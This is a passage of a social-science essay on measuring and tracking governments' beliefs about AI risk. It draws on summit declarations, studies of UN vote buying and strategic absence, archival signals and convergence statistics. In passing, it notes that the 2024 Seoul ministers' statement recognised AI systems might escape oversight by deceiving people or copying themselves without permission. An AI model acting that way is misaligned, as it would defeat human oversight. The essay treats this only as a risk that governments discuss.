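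HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School programme on the law of armed conflict, was more cautious. It compiled materials that appear to express states' legal views, from formal statements to remarks by officials who seem able to speak for their governments, and warned that including a document did not settle its legal significance. The compilation can't provide a single summary number, but it lets readers judge the wording themselves. A good recoding would keep the quotations and record separately whether a government wants a treaty, what the treaty should cover, and whether the government spoke for itself or through a group.

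### The AI summit declarations

Hosts of the AI summits write declarations that they hope most invited governments will sign. Since 2023, the number of signatories has grown, while the wording on severe risks has weakened.

| Summit | Governments behind the main text | United States | China | Severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models |
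| Seoul, 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Specific dangers, including weapons and evading human oversight |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | Did not sign | Signed | General reference to safety and to the earlier summits |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 | Signed | Signed | General call for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI |

Siddiqui and colleagues treat the US and Chinese signatures on the Bletchley Declaration as evidence of shared concern about catastrophic misuse and loss of control. This is some of the best evidence of its kind, because the hosts could have written a vaguer text. But the declaration did not require signatories to limit any system, so a government that doubted these risks had little reason not to sign.

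The Seoul ministers were more specific, recognising that an AI system might help people make chemical or biological weapons, or might escape oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China did not join their statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed a separate set of safety commitments for companies. China may have stayed out because it disliked the wording or the group of countries behind it, so its absence is poor evidence that it had become less worried since Bletchley.

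The Paris statement concentrated on access to AI, sustainability and work. Signatories praised the earlier summits for their progress on safety but did not repeat the warning of catastrophic harm. China signed, while Britain and the United States refused. A British government spokesperson said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address hard questions about national security. Vance, who led the American delegation, warned against excessive regulation. An analyst who recorded only signatures would code the two refusals as agreement, even though Britain wanted a stronger text on at least one kind of risk and the United States wanted less emphasis on risk in general.

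The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which relied on voluntary measures. The American endorsement was compatible with Kratsios's rejection of global governance at the same summit, because the declaration created none.

Counting signatures would show support for AI safety growing from 28 countries to more than 80, while scoring the wording would show concern about severe risks peaking in Seoul and then falling. Neither trend measures belief well, because hosts decided whom to invite and what to write, and Britain invited far fewer countries than India did. The number of governments that refused to sign is therefore as important as the number that signed.

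The separate summits on military AI show this more clearly. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, China endorsed the first declaration, in The Hague in 2023, but abstained from the second, in Seoul in 2024, which more than 60 countries signed, including the United States. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The text was not binding. Its 20 points included human oversight of weapons, clear chains of command and training for personnel, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026).

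The drop from more than 60 signatures to 35 could have happened without any change in governments' beliefs about military AI or their concern for human oversight. UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*, citing Reuters, reports that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. The 2026 text was also meant to put the earlier principles into practice, according to CIGI, and governments often find practical steps harder to accept than principles.

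### Signatures on weakened texts

A signature shows that a government preferred signing the final text to staying out. If the host removed the difficult parts before signing, it does not show whether the government would have accepted them.

Suppose a host invites 60 governments and drafts a declaration that warns of AI escaping human control. Thirty would sign it. The host deletes the warning, and 58 sign. The next year another host invites the same governments and keeps the warning, and 33 sign. Signatures have fallen from 58 to 33, but the number of governments willing to accept the warning has risen from 30 to 33. (All these numbers are invented.)

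Earlier drafts would help show how governments that signed the same text differed over a warning removed from it. A government that fought to keep the warning probably took it seriously, while one that signed only after its removal may have rejected the warning or merely disliked its consequences. The Geneva talks are easier to study this way than the AI summits, because researchers can compare the public October draft mandate with the November result. Hosts of the AI summits do not routinely publish their drafts, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the final text, the list of signatories, and any reasons given by governments that refused to sign.

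## How far public positions depart from private ones

A government may support a text it privately dislikes because a more powerful state rewards its support. American influence at the UN is the best-studied case, since US law makes a country's record on important votes a criterion for aid. On these votes from the mid-1980s to 2000, democracies sided with the United States 41% of the time, while other countries did so 29% of the time. Democracies might have agreed with the United States more often, or they might have faced more American pressure.

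### Votes and American aid

To separate these explanations, Carter and Stone (2014), in *Democracy and Multilateralism*, modeled each important vote as a game with two moves. First, a country that receives American aid votes with or against the United States. The United States then decides whether to cut the country's aid if it voted against, or increase it if it voted in support. The country anticipates this, so its vote depends on what it thinks of the American position, how much a change in aid would matter to it, and how likely the United States is to carry out the threat or promise.

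If opposing the United States without consequences has a value of 0, the country compares two quantities:

value of opposing = p × P

value of supporting = q × R + (1 − q) × N

Here p is the probability of punishment and q is the probability of a reward. P is the value to the country of opposing and losing aid, R is the value of supporting and gaining aid, and N is the value of supporting and getting nothing. The model adds random error, partly because ambassadors may be poorly briefed, so the country doesn't always choose the higher-value option. If d is the value of supporting minus the value of opposing, the probability of support is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

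Suppose a country mildly dislikes the American position. Supporting it is worth −1 to the country, and opposing it and losing aid is worth −10. (These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out rewards.) If the chance of losing aid is 5%, opposing is worth −0.5 on average and the country supports the United States 38% of the time. If the chance is 16%, opposing is worth −1.6 and support rises to 65%. The country dislikes the American position as much as before, but an analyst who treated votes as preferences would conclude that it had changed its mind.

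The United States doesn't announce which aid cuts are punishments, so Carter and Stone had to infer them. They predicted each country's yearly aid payments from the amounts already promised and from earlier payments, and counted a payment as a punishment or reward only if it fell outside the prediction's 95% confidence interval. In 14,337 votes by 136 countries, a punishment followed 4.6% of votes against the United States and a reward followed 7% of votes with it.

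Carter and Stone found that the United States puts more pressure on democracies. It was 66% more likely to punish a democracy for opposing it than a country midway between autocracy and democracy, and about twice as likely to reward a democracy for supporting it. They suggest that extra money for dictators is unpopular in Congress, and that the dictatorships that receive aid are often too important to American strategy to punish.

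They also argue that democracies like American positions less than their votes suggest. When the United States voted yes, and was most likely to punish opposition, democracies supported it more than 99% of the time. When it voted no, they supported it only 10% of the time, compared with 12.5% for mixed regimes. This second conclusion is less secure because the most autocratic countries supported American no votes even less often (7%), and the model's estimate of how much democracies disliked complying was not statistically significant.

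Nicaragua shows how hard it can be to tell whether a vote is sincere. In 1991, Violeta Chamorro's new government voted with the United States on a resolution about Middle East peace, and the United States released additional aid. The next year, Nicaragua opposed the United States on all but one important vote, and the United States cut its aid to the country. According to Carter and Stone, these later votes, including some on Cuba, were apparently meant to win over the Sandinista opposition at home. An analyst who discounted the 1991 vote as bought could therefore be wrong to treat the 1992 votes as sincere.

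### The challenge to the model

Carter and Stone assume in their model that, after accounting for wealth, trade, alliances and similar factors, nothing else links a country's vote to the American aid decision. Chiou, Hug and Høyland (2020), in *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly*, doubt this because the United States may also give aid in advance to a country that has been voting against it, to win it over. They cite Woo and Chung (2018), who found that after the Cold War, countries whose votes moved away from the American position were likely to receive more aid. In their own data for 1984 to 2014, Chiou and colleagues also found cases where aid rose after a country had voted against the United States.

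The researchers built a version of the model that allows such hidden links. They also changed how it calculates uncertainty, because a country's wealth, alliances and political system are the same for every important vote in a year, and counting each vote separately inflates the number of observations more than tenfold. After these changes, almost none of the main findings held. Their preliminary results suggested that non-democracies were, if anything, more sensitive than democracies to American rewards and punishments.

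This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. The estimated hidden links were all close to zero, with standard errors of 0.4 to 0.5, so the true links could be absent or quite strong. The draft was also incomplete, and its results come from 3,822 observations instead of 14,337. A simpler check in its appendix is more informative. Chiou and colleagues kept the original assumption of no hidden links but estimated all parts of the model together. The United States was still more likely to punish and reward democracies, but the estimated effects of democracy on the recipients' own preferences changed sign.

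The evidence about which countries the United States pressures is therefore better than the evidence about what those countries would do without pressure. A researcher studying beliefs needs the second kind. This problem is general, because even when aid payments are on record, nobody can observe how a country would have voted without them.

Pressure can also distort trends, because countries' votes can move closer together or further apart when the United States changes whom it pressures, even if their beliefs stay the same. Carter and Stone found that during the Cold War, an alliance with the United States cut a country's chance of being punished by more than two-thirds, but afterwards allies were slightly more likely than others to be punished.

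### Other inducements

Governments can also reward votes through international lenders. Heraty and Kilby cite work by Dreher and Sturm on vote buying through the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Carter and Stone describe Thacker's finding that countries whose votes moved towards the American position were more likely to receive IMF loans. They also describe Kuziemko and Werker's finding that American aid to a country rose significantly when it joined the Security Council as a temporary member and fell again when it left.

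The second result is better evidence of an attempt to buy influence. A country's votes may move closer to the American position because its views have sincerely changed, and whatever changed them may also have made it a more attractive borrower. But its views are unlikely to change exactly when it joins and leaves the Council. Temporary members may therefore face more pressure over what they say in the Council's debates on AI than over their speeches in the General Debate.

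Heraty and Kilby also describe research by Dreher and Jensen showing that countries often vote with the United States more after a new leader takes office, but mostly on the votes that the State Department has marked as important. A leader who had adopted American views would presumably move on the other votes too. Researchers could make the same comparison for AI by checking whether a government that changed its AI vote also changed its votes on related subjects that no great power was lobbying about.

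American pressure probably explains little of the majority for the resolution on military AI. Only four other states voted against it with the United States in 2025, including Russia and North Korea. If American diplomats asked aid recipients to vote no, almost none did. Aid records are worth checking for Burundi, a poor country that voted no, though its vote alone is not evidence of a bargain.

### Staying away from a vote

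A government may skip a vote to avoid choosing between two powerful friends. In March 2014 the General Assembly condemned the referendum that Russia had organised in Crimea, by 100 votes to 11 with 58 abstentions. More than 20 other states, including Israel, were absent. *Your Silence Speaks Volumes* (Coggins and Morse, 2022) reports that Russia's ambassador had lobbied hard against the resolution, and that Israel's absence pleased Russia and angered the United States.

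Coggins and Morse count an absence as "strategic" if a country misses one vote but takes part in another on the same day. About 10% of possible votes from 1990 to 2014 were absences, and about 3% were strategic absences. In December 1995, when China and France were lobbying against a text on nuclear testing, 22 countries missed the vote on it but cast others the same day. Fourteen of them voted immediately before and after it, a pattern that random lateness explains poorly.

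A country may also miss a vote because a powerful state asked it to. A State Department official told Coggins that all five permanent members of the Security Council quietly encourage small countries to stay away, and said of the American delegation, "We generally count it as a 'win' when our advice is accepted". When the United States considered a vote important, countries not allied with it were about half a percentage point more likely to be strategically absent, and allies were less likely. The increase is small in absolute terms, but strategic absences are uncommon.

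Some absent countries were not allowed to vote. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country that owes two years' dues loses its vote unless the Assembly grants an exemption. Coggins and Morse linked this rule to nearly half of the cases in which a country missed more than half the votes in a year. The rule mattered most in the 1990s, when peacekeeping costs drove up dues.

In February 2026, 72 members missed the vote to appoint the UN's scientific panel on AI. A few may have been barred from voting, since voting bans take effect in January, but bans can't explain most of the absences if they were about as common as in January 2022, when eight countries faced one. Other members may have had nobody free to attend, or may have wanted to avoid choosing between the United States and the panel's supporters. Researchers could narrow the possibilities by checking which countries were banned and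 which voted on anything else that day. If the Assembly held no other recorded vote that day, though, the same-day rule could not identify any strategic absences.

Coggins and Morse tested how much the treatment of absences affects ideal points by recalculating them twice, counting strategic absences first as abstentions and then as votes with the United States. Both choices changed the estimates, and Coggins and Morse suggest that the United States may have more ideological allies than the usual method shows. That is possible, but counting an absence as a vote with the United States assumes that the absent country agrees with it. A country that stays away because an American diplomat asked it to has shown that it is willing to do the United States a favour, but it may still disagree with the American position.

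### Correcting a vote afterwards

The corrections that delegations file after a vote help check whether absences were deliberate. Heraty and Kilby found 5,894 corrections among about 1.2 million individual votes, or one in 200. About three-quarters came from countries that had not voted, and 90% of these said they would have voted yes.

If absences were random accidents, the share of yes votes should be about the same among corrected votes as among votes that states cast and left unchanged. But only 79% of the unchanged votes were yes, a lower share than among the corrected ones. Heraty and Kilby conclude that the errors, the corrections or both are not random. Some governments may wait to see which side wins and then join it. The pattern could also arise without any strategy, because poor countries miss more votes and may also tend to vote yes more often.

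The results on corrected absences can also be read in more than one way. Countries were about twice as likely to correct an absence that was strategic by Coggins and Morse's definition as any other absence. A government that had stayed away to avoid taking sides would normally have little reason to announce its side later, so many of these absences may have been accidents, such as a delegate leaving the room at the wrong time. But countries were less likely to correct an absence when the United States had marked the vote as important, as one would expect if more of those absences were intentional.

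Heraty and Kilby also found that countries were less likely to miss a vote when the United States opposed China or Russia, which seems to contradict the idea that governments avoid such disputes. Coggins and Morse had found that when the United States and Russia disagreed, countries close to Russia were less likely to be strategically absent, while neutral countries and those closer to the United States were more likely to be. An average across all countries could conceal this difference. The two studies also cover different years, and Heraty and Kilby count all absences, not just strategic ones.

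A correction can itself be strategic. Because the State Department's annual report to Congress uses the original votes, a government could miss a vote to please the United States, then correct the record to please its own public or its bloc. Heraty and Kilby did find that countries were more likely to correct a vote that differed from their bloc's. Loyalty to the bloc would explain this, but so would a shared interest in the subject.

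For AI votes, it would be sensible to record both the original vote and any later correction, along with the delegation's size and how the country's bloc voted. If a tiny mission misses a vote at the end of a long day and later corrects its absence to a yes, the correction probably reflects its instructions. A large delegation that misses only the AI vote and never corrects the record is more likely to have stayed away on purpose, though its absence won't show which side it privately favoured.

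### Comparing public and private words

All of this evidence is indirect because researchers have to guess at private views from public behaviour. When archives open, they can compare the two. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) makes this comparison on a large scale for the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union threatened to cut off Western access to West Berlin. The paper examines what most affected American officials' estimates of Soviet resolve, or willingness to use force.

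They collected more than 18,000 documents:

- 3,977 State Department documents, mostly cables, which recorded what Soviet officials said in private;
- 10,715 translations of Soviet public statements and broadcasts;
- 3,726 internal White House documents, which recorded what American officials thought.

They split the documents into 300-word passages and coded between 500 and 800 from each collection by hand. A program trained on these examples estimated the probability that each remaining passage expressed or described Soviet resolve. They also used *New York Times* reports to identify 91 hostile actions, such as building the Berlin Wall, testing nuclear weapons and stopping military convoys.

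They then tested whether the White House produced more documents expressing concern about Soviet resolve in weeks with more threats or hostile actions. The average was about 2.5 such documents a week. In the models limited to high-ranking Soviet officials, the long-run increases were as follows:

| One additional event | Increase in White House documents expressing concern |
|---|---|
| Hostile action | 12–15% |
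| Private threat | 5–8% |
| Public threat | 2–3%, not statistically significant |

Katagiri and Min conclude that actions influenced the White House most, private words less, and public words least. They think public statements are less effective because there are so many and each has to address several audiences at once. Private messages can be more precise. When President Kennedy accepted the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's proposal for a secret correspondence in 1961, he wrote that their letters could be "free from the polemics of the 'cold war' debate".

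The ranking of private above public words is less certain than it looks, because a significant effect of private threats and an insignificant effect of public ones do not prove that the two effects differ. A rough calculation from the reported standard errors, treating the estimates as independent, puts the gap at 1.3 standard errors in one of the models for high-ranking officials and 0.6 in the other, while analysts usually want about two. Only one of the four main models has a gap that large, and it includes statements from all Soviet sources and has no additional controls.

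Public and private statements differed more clearly in tone. The Soviet Union apparently sounded more threatening in private. Outside the peak of the crisis, the average probability that a passage expressed willingness to use force was 0.46 for private statements by high-ranking officials and 0.31 for public ones. At the peak in 1961, the public average rose to 0.37, while the private average hardly moved. Someone who followed only the public statements would have seen the Soviet position harden, a change that is barely visible in the private ones.

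Selection may explain part of this difference. Translators recorded public statements in bulk, while American diplomats chose which private remarks to report and were probably more likely to report a threat than a routine conversation. The study also covers a single crisis and uses only American archives. It assumes that if private threats and White House concern rose in the same week, the threats helped cause the concern.

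A private statement to an adversary is still an attempt to influence that adversary. Khrushchev could bluff in a meeting as well as in a speech. The White House documents are evidence of what American officials believed about the Soviet Union, but the cables are weaker evidence of what Soviet leaders believed. A researcher needs internal Soviet records for that. Katagiri and Min cite the historian Vladislav Zubok, who used primary documents to examine Khrushchev's public ultimatum of November 1958. Zubok concluded that it was "ninety percent improvisation" and that Khrushchev probably still hoped for a peaceful settlement.

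### Which private records become public

Even internal records can mislead if the ones that become public are unrepresentative. Officials who review old files may hold back the most embarrassing documents. Leakers can release only what they have access to, and may choose documents that expose hypocrisy.

In a hypothetical example, a foreign ministry has 100 documents on AI, 40 of which contradict its public position. If official reviewers release 90% of the consistent documents and 30% of the contradictory ones, only 18% of the released documents will contradict that position. If a leaker publishes 10% of the consistent documents and half of the contradictory ones, 77% of the leaked documents will contradict it. Neither figure is close to the true 40%, and collecting more documents from the same source would not correct the bias.

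The Berlin archives seem less censored than most. Katagiri and Min found that reviewers had blacked out passages in fewer than 1% of the documents. The files even included plans for an American nuclear first strike, which officials would have had strong reasons to hide. But the documents were released only after several decades. In 2018, American documents of this kind were mostly declassified only up to 1978. With the same 40-year delay, the records of the 2023 Bletchley summit would become available in about 2063.

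Until then, researchers studying AI will have little more than occasional accounts from participants, successive drafts of texts, and leaks. These sources can show that a government asked for a particular deletion. They are much less likely to show whether its officials thought AI might escape human control, because a negotiator can argue about a paragraph without mentioning the ministry's assessment.

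### Costly acts as evidence of belief

Without private records, the best alternative is to look at what governments give up to reduce AI risk. Almost any government can call AI dangerous in a speech without giving up much. If its officials think the danger is imaginary, it is harder to explain why it would spend money, annoy powerful companies or accept limits on its own freedom.

International relations scholars distinguish between sinking costs, which means spending resources now, and tying hands, which means making it harder to back out later. A budget for testing AI models is mainly a sunk cost, while a binding law mainly ties a government's hands. Neither is enough to show what a government believes, because governments usually have several reasons for policies like these.

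| Act | Cost to the government | Belief it may reflect | Another possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding AI safety research | Money for other programmes | The risks are real enough to study | Support for local universities |
| Creating a safety institute | Money and scarce experts | Officials need their own assessment of advanced AI | Prestige, especially before a summit |
| Passing a binding law | Conflict with companies, less freedom to change course | Voluntary promises are not enough | Consumer protection or help for local firms |
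| Restricting chip exports | Lost sales and possible retaliation | Advanced AI would be dangerous in a rival's hands | Keeping a commercial or military lead |
| Requiring access for outside testers | Disputes with companies, possible leaks of their secrets | Developers may miss or hide dangers | Learning how foreign systems work |

Chip export controls are poor evidence that a government fears losing control of AI, even though they may be the most expensive policy in the table. A government that considered AI perfectly controllable would have an equally strong reason to keep it from a military rival. A small programme to test whether models evade human oversight would cost far less but be better evidence, because a government that thought models couldn't evade oversight would have little reason to fund it. A policy's cost therefore matters less as evidence than whether a government without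 this fear would also have paid it.

A policy's details can help show why a government adopted it. A safety institute with a permanent budget, staff who can run their own tests, and a duty to report on loss of control is better evidence of concern than one that exists mainly to host conferences. Whether the policy survives once it becomes inconvenient also matters. President Trump could on his own rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, whereas repealing a statute would have required a majority in Congress.

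Researchers also have to compare the cost of an act with what a country can afford. An institute that would be a minor expense for the United States could be unaffordable for Malawi, and a country with no leading AI company cannot require one to admit testers. If researchers treated the absence of these policies as a lack of concern, poor countries would appear unworried because they were poor. Costly acts are therefore most useful for studying governments with large budgets or important AI industries, and for following one government over time.

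Observers can also misread expensive actions. During the 1973 Middle East war, the United States put its nuclear forces on high alert to show its resolve, but Katagiri and Min recount that many Soviet leaders thought President Nixon had done it to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. Researchers can misread a budget in the same way.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

In December 2026, US officials were urging a faster switch to new encryption standards after learning privately of weaknesses that AI had found in cryptography now in use, the cybersecurity news site The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

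The switch itself reveals little, because governments already wanted it as protection against quantum computers. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had earlier urged businesses to start moving to systems that such computers could not break, The Record reported. The push to move faster is more informative, because officials who doubted the finding would have had little reason to tell people to hurry, particularly since a rushed change to sensitive networks is expensive and can introduce faults.

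Suppose 80% of governments that believed such a finding would, within days, call for a faster switch to new encryption, compared with 5% of those that didn't. If a government was equally likely to believe the finding or not beforehand, its call would raise the probability that it did to 94%. These percentages are invented, but the 5% is low because few governments would hurry to replace encryption they thought was secure.

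The warnings are good evidence only that American and British officials thought AI had found real weaknesses in important security systems. Those weaknesses would be just as dangerous if human spies exploited them, so the warnings aren't evidence that the officials expected AI to act against its developers' wishes. Trump's mockery of people who predict disaster from AI is also compatible with the warnings, because an administration can take AI's abilities very seriously and still expect people to remain in charge of it.

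The warnings were also only statements, and network operators would bear much of the cost of following them. The governments' later actions would be stronger evidence of what they believed, such as setting earlier deadlines for their own departments and paying for the work. If they urged everyone else to hurry but didn't change their own schedules, the warnings would look more like ordinary caution.

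### Why public positions may matter anyway

Audience cost theory, which the political scientist James Fearon developed in the 1990s, offers a reasonable argument for worrying less about what governments privately think. It holds that a public commitment is credible because a leader who abandons it will suffer politically. On this view, a prime minister who promises binding rules for AI has a political reason to keep the promise, even if it was insincere. Katagiri and Min note that the theory implies public statements should be much more credible than private ones, the reverse of what they found.

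Their results don't refute it, because they measured how one audience reacted, not whether the speakers later felt bound. Khrushchev's 1958 ultimatum offers some support for each side. Khrushchev largely improvised it, but the Soviet government repeated its terms in a formal diplomatic note less than three weeks later, so the public statement became policy. However, the Western powers refused to give way, and he had withdrawn the ultimatum by the following May.

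Officials in the same government also say different things, which weakens any single commitment. In a summary of the study, Min argued that President Trump's threats against North Korea in 2017 and early 2018 committed the United States to less than people feared, because the threats were inconsistent and other members of the administration were making more measured statements at the same time. The American position on AI was similarly inconsistent in September 2026, when Trump and his science adviser took different tones about the dangers.

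So far, there is little sign that public positions on AI bind governments strongly. The United States reversed its earlier positions on military AI and on the scientific panel. But these positions were easy to abandon, since neither resolution was binding and few American voters would have heard of them. A fairer test would be whether leaders keep promises they made prominently at home when doing so becomes difficult.

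Research on vote buying gives a better reason to take public positions seriously. Governments evidently think that other governments' public positions are worth money and effort, even when they know that some are insincere. Carter and Stone argue that the United States pays aid recipients for their votes in order to look less isolated and to gain legitimacy for its policies. It cannot be paying to change the result, because the resolutions it considers important nearly always pass whatever an individual recipient does. Russia likewise lobbied hard over a resolution on Crimea that could not force it to leave.

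## How convergence or divergence could be tracked over time

Two governments can come to agree that AI is dangerous while moving further apart over what to do about it. Anyone who claims convergence therefore has to say what is converging. For AI risk, the main candidates are attention, stated belief, preferred policy and conduct.

The table gives invented scores for governments A and B before and after a serious AI accident.

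| Measure | Before (A, B) | After (A, B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: percentage of a speech spent on AI | 1, 9 | 10, 11 | 8, then 1 |
| Stated belief: how likely loss of control is, 0–10 | 3, 7 | 6, 7 | 4, then 1 |
| Preferred policy: support for binding international limits, 0–10 | 4, 6 | 2, 9 | 2, then 7 |
| Conduct: strictness of the government's own AI laws, 0–10 | 1, 2 | 1, 5 | 1, then 4 |

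The accident convinces both governments that the danger is real. A decides that it needs the most advanced systems before a rival gets them, while B decides that everybody should slow down. An index that averaged the four rows would not show that the governments now agree about the danger but disagree about how to respond.

Attention to AI can also rise without governments converging. By the Assembly president's count, the share of delegations that raised AI in the General Debate went from about 3% in 2022 to 66% in 2026. Governments became less alike in whether they raised AI, because in 2022 nearly all of them didn't mention it. They would become alike again if the share approached 100%.

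The link between how much a party says about an issue and its position on it can differ even within one policy area. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (Corti and Siraj, 2026) used language models to score 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election. Attention and position were related for environmental protection but independent for climate change.

### Statistics of agreement

Suppose five states score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale of stated belief from 0 to 10, and some years later score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The mean, m, rises from 5 to 7, so the states have become more worried on average. The mean says nothing about whether they agree. For that, the usual statistic is the standard deviation:

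standard deviation = √(Σ(xᵢ − m)² / n)

Here xᵢ is the score of state i and n is the number of states. In the first year the squared distances from the mean are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, which average 4, so the standard deviation is 2.0. In the later year they average 2, and the standard deviation is 1.4. These states have converged on a more worried view. The standard deviation could also have fallen because they converged on the view that the danger is imaginary, so researchers should always report the mean alongside it.

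The average pairwise distance is the average gap across all pairs of states. It falls from 2.8 to 2.0 in the example. It's easier to explain than the standard deviation and depends less on one or two extreme states, because it doesn't square the gaps.

Neither statistic can tell a group of states spread evenly along the scale from one that has split into two camps. A simple measure of camps is to put the states in order, cut the list in two where this leaves the least variation inside each part, and calculate

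division into camps = variation between the two parts / total variation

A value of 100% means that all the states in each camp have the same score. Evenly spaced scores already give about 75%, so only values well above that suggest camps. The last column of the table shows a different outcome for the later year, in which the five states score 5, 5, 5, 9 and 9.

| Statistic | First year | Later year | Later year with two camps |
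|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 7 | 6.6 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Average pairwise distance | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Division into camps | 67% | 75% | 100% |

In the last case, the middle ground between governments has disappeared, which is probably worse for a negotiator. The standard deviation did not change, however, and the average pairwise distance fell slightly, which would suggest a little more agreement.

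Researchers already use average pairwise statistics for UN votes. *A Dynamic Additive and Multiplicative Effects Model* (2018) lists the average similarity of states' votes on important resolutions for each year from 1983 to 2014. It was 0.70 in 1983, 0.84 in 1991, 0.73 in 2001, 0.75 in 2013 and 0.85 in 2014. The average pair of states had only about 10 important votes in common in 2013 and 12 in 2014, so a change in which resolutions were included could have produced much of the rise between those years. The same problem could affect averages based on AI votes, which are even rarer.

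All of these statistics count Malta as much as China. If the aim is to predict whether governments will restrain the most powerful AI systems, the views of the few that host leading developers matter far more. A weighted version gives each state a weight wᵢ, such as its share of the world's AI computing power, with the weights adding up to 1:

weighted mean = Σwᵢxᵢ

weighted standard deviation = √(Σwᵢ(xᵢ − weighted mean)²)

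Weighting states by computing power can reverse the conclusion about whether their views are converging. Suppose the states that scored 5 and 6 in the first year each have 45% of the computing power, and the other three share the remaining 10%. By the later year, the first state is still at 5, the second has risen to 9, and the other three have moved to 6, 7 and 8. The unweighted standard deviation falls from 2.0 to 1.4, but the weighted one doubles from about 0.95 to 1.9 because the two states with the most computing power have moved apart.

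The weights should stay fixed during any comparison. If two states' scores stay at 3 and 8 while their shares of computing power change from 50% each to 70% and 30%, the weighted mean drops from 5.5 to 4.5 even though neither government has changed its view. A researcher can update the weights every few years, as long as the old and new series overlap. It is sensible to publish the unweighted figures too, because governments without large AI industries can still decide what the UN adopts.

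### False convergence

Measured differences between states consist partly of error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

observed variance = true variance + error variance

Suppose the true variance in governments' stated beliefs is 3 in each of two years. In the first year, most speeches contain only a few sentences about AI, so the error variance is 1, the observed variance is 4 and the observed standard deviation is 2.0. By the second year, speeches on AI are longer and the error variance has fallen to 0.2, so the observed variance is 3.2 and the observed standard deviation is 1.8. A chart of the observed standard deviation would show governments converging, even though the true spread of their stated beliefs has not changed.

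Longer speeches reduce the error because each sentence is another measurement of the same position. If the scores of single sentences vary around a speaker's average with a variance of 5, averaging five sentences gives an error variance of 1, and averaging twenty-five gives 0.2. Governments can therefore seem to converge just because their speeches got longer. This is a serious problem for AI in particular, because governments went from barely mentioning it to discussing it at length within a few years. If AI later drops down the agenda and speeches get shorter, governments will seem to diverge.

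The remedy is to estimate the error and subtract it. In *Treating words as data with error*, Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov (2009) estimated the error for more than 3,000 party manifestos by bootstrapping, then used such estimates to correct biased conclusions in published work. To bootstrap a speech with ten coded sentences, a computer draws ten at random, replacing each after it is drawn, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the speech's score from the draw and repeats the process a thousand times. The variance of those scores estimates the error variance.

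Bootstrapping measures only random error. It won't show that a coder misreads every Chinese speech in the same way, and it is of little use for a speech with one sentence on AI.

A scale with a ceiling can also create false convergence. In the five-state example, the state at 8 could rise by at most 2 points, while the state at 2 could rise by 8. If an alarming incident raised every government's worry by the same amount, scores near the top would stop at the maximum and the lower scores would move closer to them. The codebook should therefore reserve the highest scores for statements that hardly any government makes yet.

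### Questions, states and silence

A tracking project would start by fixing its questions and keeping their wording for as long as it runs. A short list might be:

- Does the government say that advanced AI could escape human control?
- Does it say how likely or how soon this is?
- Does it support binding international limits on the most capable systems?
- Does its own law require outside testing of those systems?

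When the technology changes, the researchers can add a question and keep asking the old ones. If they reword an old question, its later scores can't be compared with its earlier ones. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026) measured how much wording matters when language models place political parties in the Middle East and North Africa. Adding written definitions of the scales moved scores by an average of 1.8 points on a 21-point scale. It also brought two models' scores closer together, so the definitions were an improvement. But a project that improved its definitions in its third year would record a false change in governments' positions.

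The project should also track the same states every year, for example all the countries with leading AI developers plus a random selection from every region. If it covers whichever states speak each year, newcomers will shift the average and the spread.

Even a fixed list includes governments that say nothing on a question in some years. Their silence is missing data, and coding it as zero can badly distort measures of convergence. Suppose that in the first year five of the ten states on a list speak about loss of control and score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, while the other five are silent. The next year the other five speak too, with the same set of scores. The standard deviation among speakers is 1.4 in both years. If silence is coded as zero, the standard deviation across all ten states falls from 3.2 to 1.4, which looks like a large convergence but only reflects more governments speaking.

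Corti and Siraj, like Le Mens and Gallego, excluded off-topic sentences when they calculated a text's average position. They say it isn't fully settled how to handle such sentences. The problem is harder with governments, because their silence can be deliberate. A government that stops mentioning loss of control after years of warnings may have changed its mind. Treating its silence as missing data doesn't show whether it has, so the researcher should publish the number of silent states next to every average.

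Measures of voting agreement also depend on how they count absences. *Taxonomies of Networks* (2010) measured agreement between countries in each Assembly session as the number of identical votes divided by the total number of resolutions voted on. By this measure, two countries with identical views look less alike when one misses a vote. Chupilkin treated absences as missing data, which avoids this problem but leaves out whatever a deliberate absence might reveal.

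### Keeping the coders constant

Coder drift is any change in scores that comes from the coders and not from the texts. A ten-year project can't keep the same coders, since people leave and companies replace language models every few months. Companies sometimes also alter a hosted model without announcing it, which can cause drift too, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes. *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) describes a further problem, that nobody else can repeat the coding once a company withdraws the model.

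The project can detect drift in its coding by having the same set of old passages, say fifty, coded again every year. Because these anchor texts never change, any change in their scores must come from the coder. If two models typically differ by about 1 point in either direction on a single passage, the average difference across fifty passages has a standard error of 0.14, which is small enough to detect a drift of 0.3 or more. Detecting smaller drifts would require more anchors.

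The average difference isn't enough, because a new model can also stretch or squeeze the scale. Suppose that on the anchor texts

new score = 1 + 0.8 × old score

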